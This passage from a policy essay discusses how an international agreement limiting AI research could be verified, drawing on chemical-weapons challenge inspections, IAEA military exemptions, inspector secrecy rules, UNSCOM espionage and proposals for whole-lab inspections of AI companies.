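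Three experts from neutral states might then read the full record at the host's site and leave without notes. They could agree on every fact and still not know whether the work was prohibited, because the text and the notes of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues conflict on this kind of work. The draft assigns questions of interpretation to its Research Controls division, in which every party has a representative. The panel could send that division a general description ("a change to how a finished model stores text") without revealing the method. Disclosing the full record would not settle this dispute, which is about the rule. It would matter if the panel found a violation, the host denied it, and other states wanted to see the evidence.

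Steps short of a challenge inspection have to settle nearly all alarms. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the agreement covered 50 data centers, split evenly between two countries, ten unresolved alarms per site each quarter would come to 1,000 a year per country.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

The less often honest hosts refuse a step, the more strongly a refusal suggests guilt. Suppose one host in ten runs a prohibited project, and every guilty host would refuse a certain step. If one honest host in 100 also refused, a host that refused would have a 92 percent chance of being guilty. If half of the honest hosts refused in order to protect their research, the chance would be only 18 percent. Honest hosts have less reason to refuse a one-bit query than a full opening, so refusing the query is much stronger evidence of guilt.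 This is a good reason to start with the query. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, inspectors must similarly begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes it a breach to refuse a challenge inspection outright. *Article IX* lets any member demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The 41-state Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so it also covers cases where a state admits them but shows them very little. The council then considers whether the state broke the rules and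 whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

No state has used this right, not even Cuba, which has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantanamo Bay. Trapp (2019) reports in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty's organization preferred to treat many lapses as deficiencies in implementation, to avoid political animosity. This cooperative approach worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria and Salisbury, England, polarized the organization's governing bodies.

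Trapp, who advised the convention's negotiators and later worked for the organization, separates technical fact-finding from the political decision about compliance. He notes that the text is vague about who makes that decision. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the council to do it. A neutral panel on agent logs would face the same limit, because governments would still decide what to do with its findings.

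The draft by Scher and colleagues sets shorter deadlines than the convention but makes inspections easier to block. An accused state has five days to explain itself, rather than the convention's ten, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call. The convention allows as many as 108 hours after inspectors enter the country. But the council can call a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto any inspection of itself. Copying the convention's rule that neither party votes would leave a two-member council with no voters. The council would need other members, and enough of them would have to be willing to vote against a superpower.

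Without an inspection, the accuser would have to rely solely on its own intelligence. It could press for sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls "protective actions", such as sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes. A host might reasonably prefer a panel to facing these measures.

### An exemption for military computing

In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear program, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board declared North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get access to the sites.

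The United States obtained its military exemption by agreement. It has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information than the agency's basic agreements do. According to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American version is nearly identical to the one for states without nuclear weapons, except for an article that exempts activities of "direct national security significance". The defense procurement rule *National security exclusion* states that the United States can declare these exclusions unilaterally. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* keeps every current or former Defense or Energy Department site of that significance out of declarations and inspections. Wide-area environmental sampling also requires a finding that the samples would not give the IAEA access to protected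 information.

This exemption does little harm to the IAEA's work. The treaty recognizes the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors are not trying to show that it has no bombs. The U.S. Code describes American participation as "completely voluntary". The United States volunteered largely to reassure industrialized states without nuclear weapons, which in 1967 were reluctant to accept inspections that the nuclear powers would escape. President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance.

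An agreement on AI research would have to limit the armed forces too, so the same exemption would remove part of what the verifier needs to check. If the example host could exempt the 2 percent of its sessions that it called military, it could hide 200 prohibited sessions among 20,000 exempt ones. A cap on the number of exempt chips would not help, because small experiments need few chips. Each side would also assume that the other was using its exemption, and would want to use its own.

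Scher and colleagues propose lighter treatment for sensitive data centers instead of an exemption, with more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits. They concede that other members may think this unfair. For agent logs, a military site could publish its commitments like any other host and answer confidential queries, but skip the steps at which people read records. Limits on the speed of the connections between its chips could let it run finished models while preventing large training runs. Small experiments would remain possible. An alarm still unresolved after the second query could not be investigated further. The two sides could agree that a military site with several unresolved alarms must either admit a panel or switch off the chips involved.

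### What inspectors may remember and repeat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has detailed secrecy rules for its staff. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to record anything they learn by chance that does not concern compliance. They may not pass information to any government, including their own, even after they leave the organisation. Each signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. The inspected state learns who will have access to its secrets before that person receives clearance.

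The OPCW's director-general can discipline anyone who leaks and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission handles disputes that involve both a state and the organization. But the organization itself is not liable to states for leaks by its staff.

Five years would cover most of the useful life of an algorithmic idea, but enforcing the rule would be harder. An inspector could pass on the engineer's idea in one conversation, and a rival laboratory that used it a few months later could plausibly claim to have thought of it independently. The inspector's government might also protect the inspector, or might have requested the leak.

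Governments have used weapons inspections to spy. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of Iraq's most dangerous weapons, using inspectors on loan from member states. In January 1999, U.S. officials acknowledged to reporters that American spies had worked undercover on its teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that U.S. intelligence services had also used the teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. By the end of the year, the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors. Saddam Hussein had some reason to suspect the inspectors, though he also had weapons programs to hide.

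Scher and colleagues do not try to separate inspection from intelligence. Under their draft, inspectors are told to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A neutral panel would therefore have to sit outside the technical body or share only its findings with that body.

### Three inspections a year or seven

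In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley drew a lesson from the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and did not come from seismologists. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

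Sampling agent logs involves the same kind of choice. Both sides can calculate the chance of detection for any sample size, but a government still has to judge what chance is good enough.

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More assurance requires more exposure, while limiting exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Better AI helps the verifier find violations, but it also helps the verifier infer secrets from the same data. The argument is persuasive for data that leave the host's control, such as power readings and compute totals, but it applies less to an auditor that works inside a sealed room. A more accurate auditor there would raise fewer false alarms, so fewer honest hosts would have to show anyone a record.

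Others doubt that verification has to wait for such tools. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of development, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, could often replace them. They assumed that governments were strongly committed to an agreement.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, go further in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja think this access would be simple to arrange because many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI agents to search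 the records, and the arrangement would require no new technology.

Choussat and Khoja argue that states can already steal these secrets through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs, which would mean that inspections expose little a rival could not already get. But theft is slow, incomplete and risky, whereas an inspector with full access could read everything on the day it was written. A company that believed its defenses worked would expect to lose a great deal from such access. Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, but anyone who reads a work log learns the method.

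Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement, but accept them because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. How much a leak matters depends partly on whether the agreement lasts. While both sides obey it, neither can use a stolen idea in a training run above the limit. If it collapsed, the rival would start the new race knowing the other's methods. A government that expects a collapse will therefore guard its logs much more closely than one that expects the agreement to hold. Daley adds that a state counting on a lasting lead would have no reason to join, however little the monitoring revealed.

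Most of these arguments come from American authors, and there is little public evidence of how much exposure China would accept. Choussat and Khoja expect China to have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual audits. China's record in arms control suggests more caution. In negotiating the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it objected to inspections based on other states' intelligence and wanted a high threshold for approving any inspection. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its council to approve an inspection, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it.

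Some Chinese scientists have supported verification that protects secrets. In Venice in September 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in calling for research on privacy-preserving ways to check developers' safety claims. The group hoped that states might eventually use such methods to check one another. The signatories did not speak for their governments.
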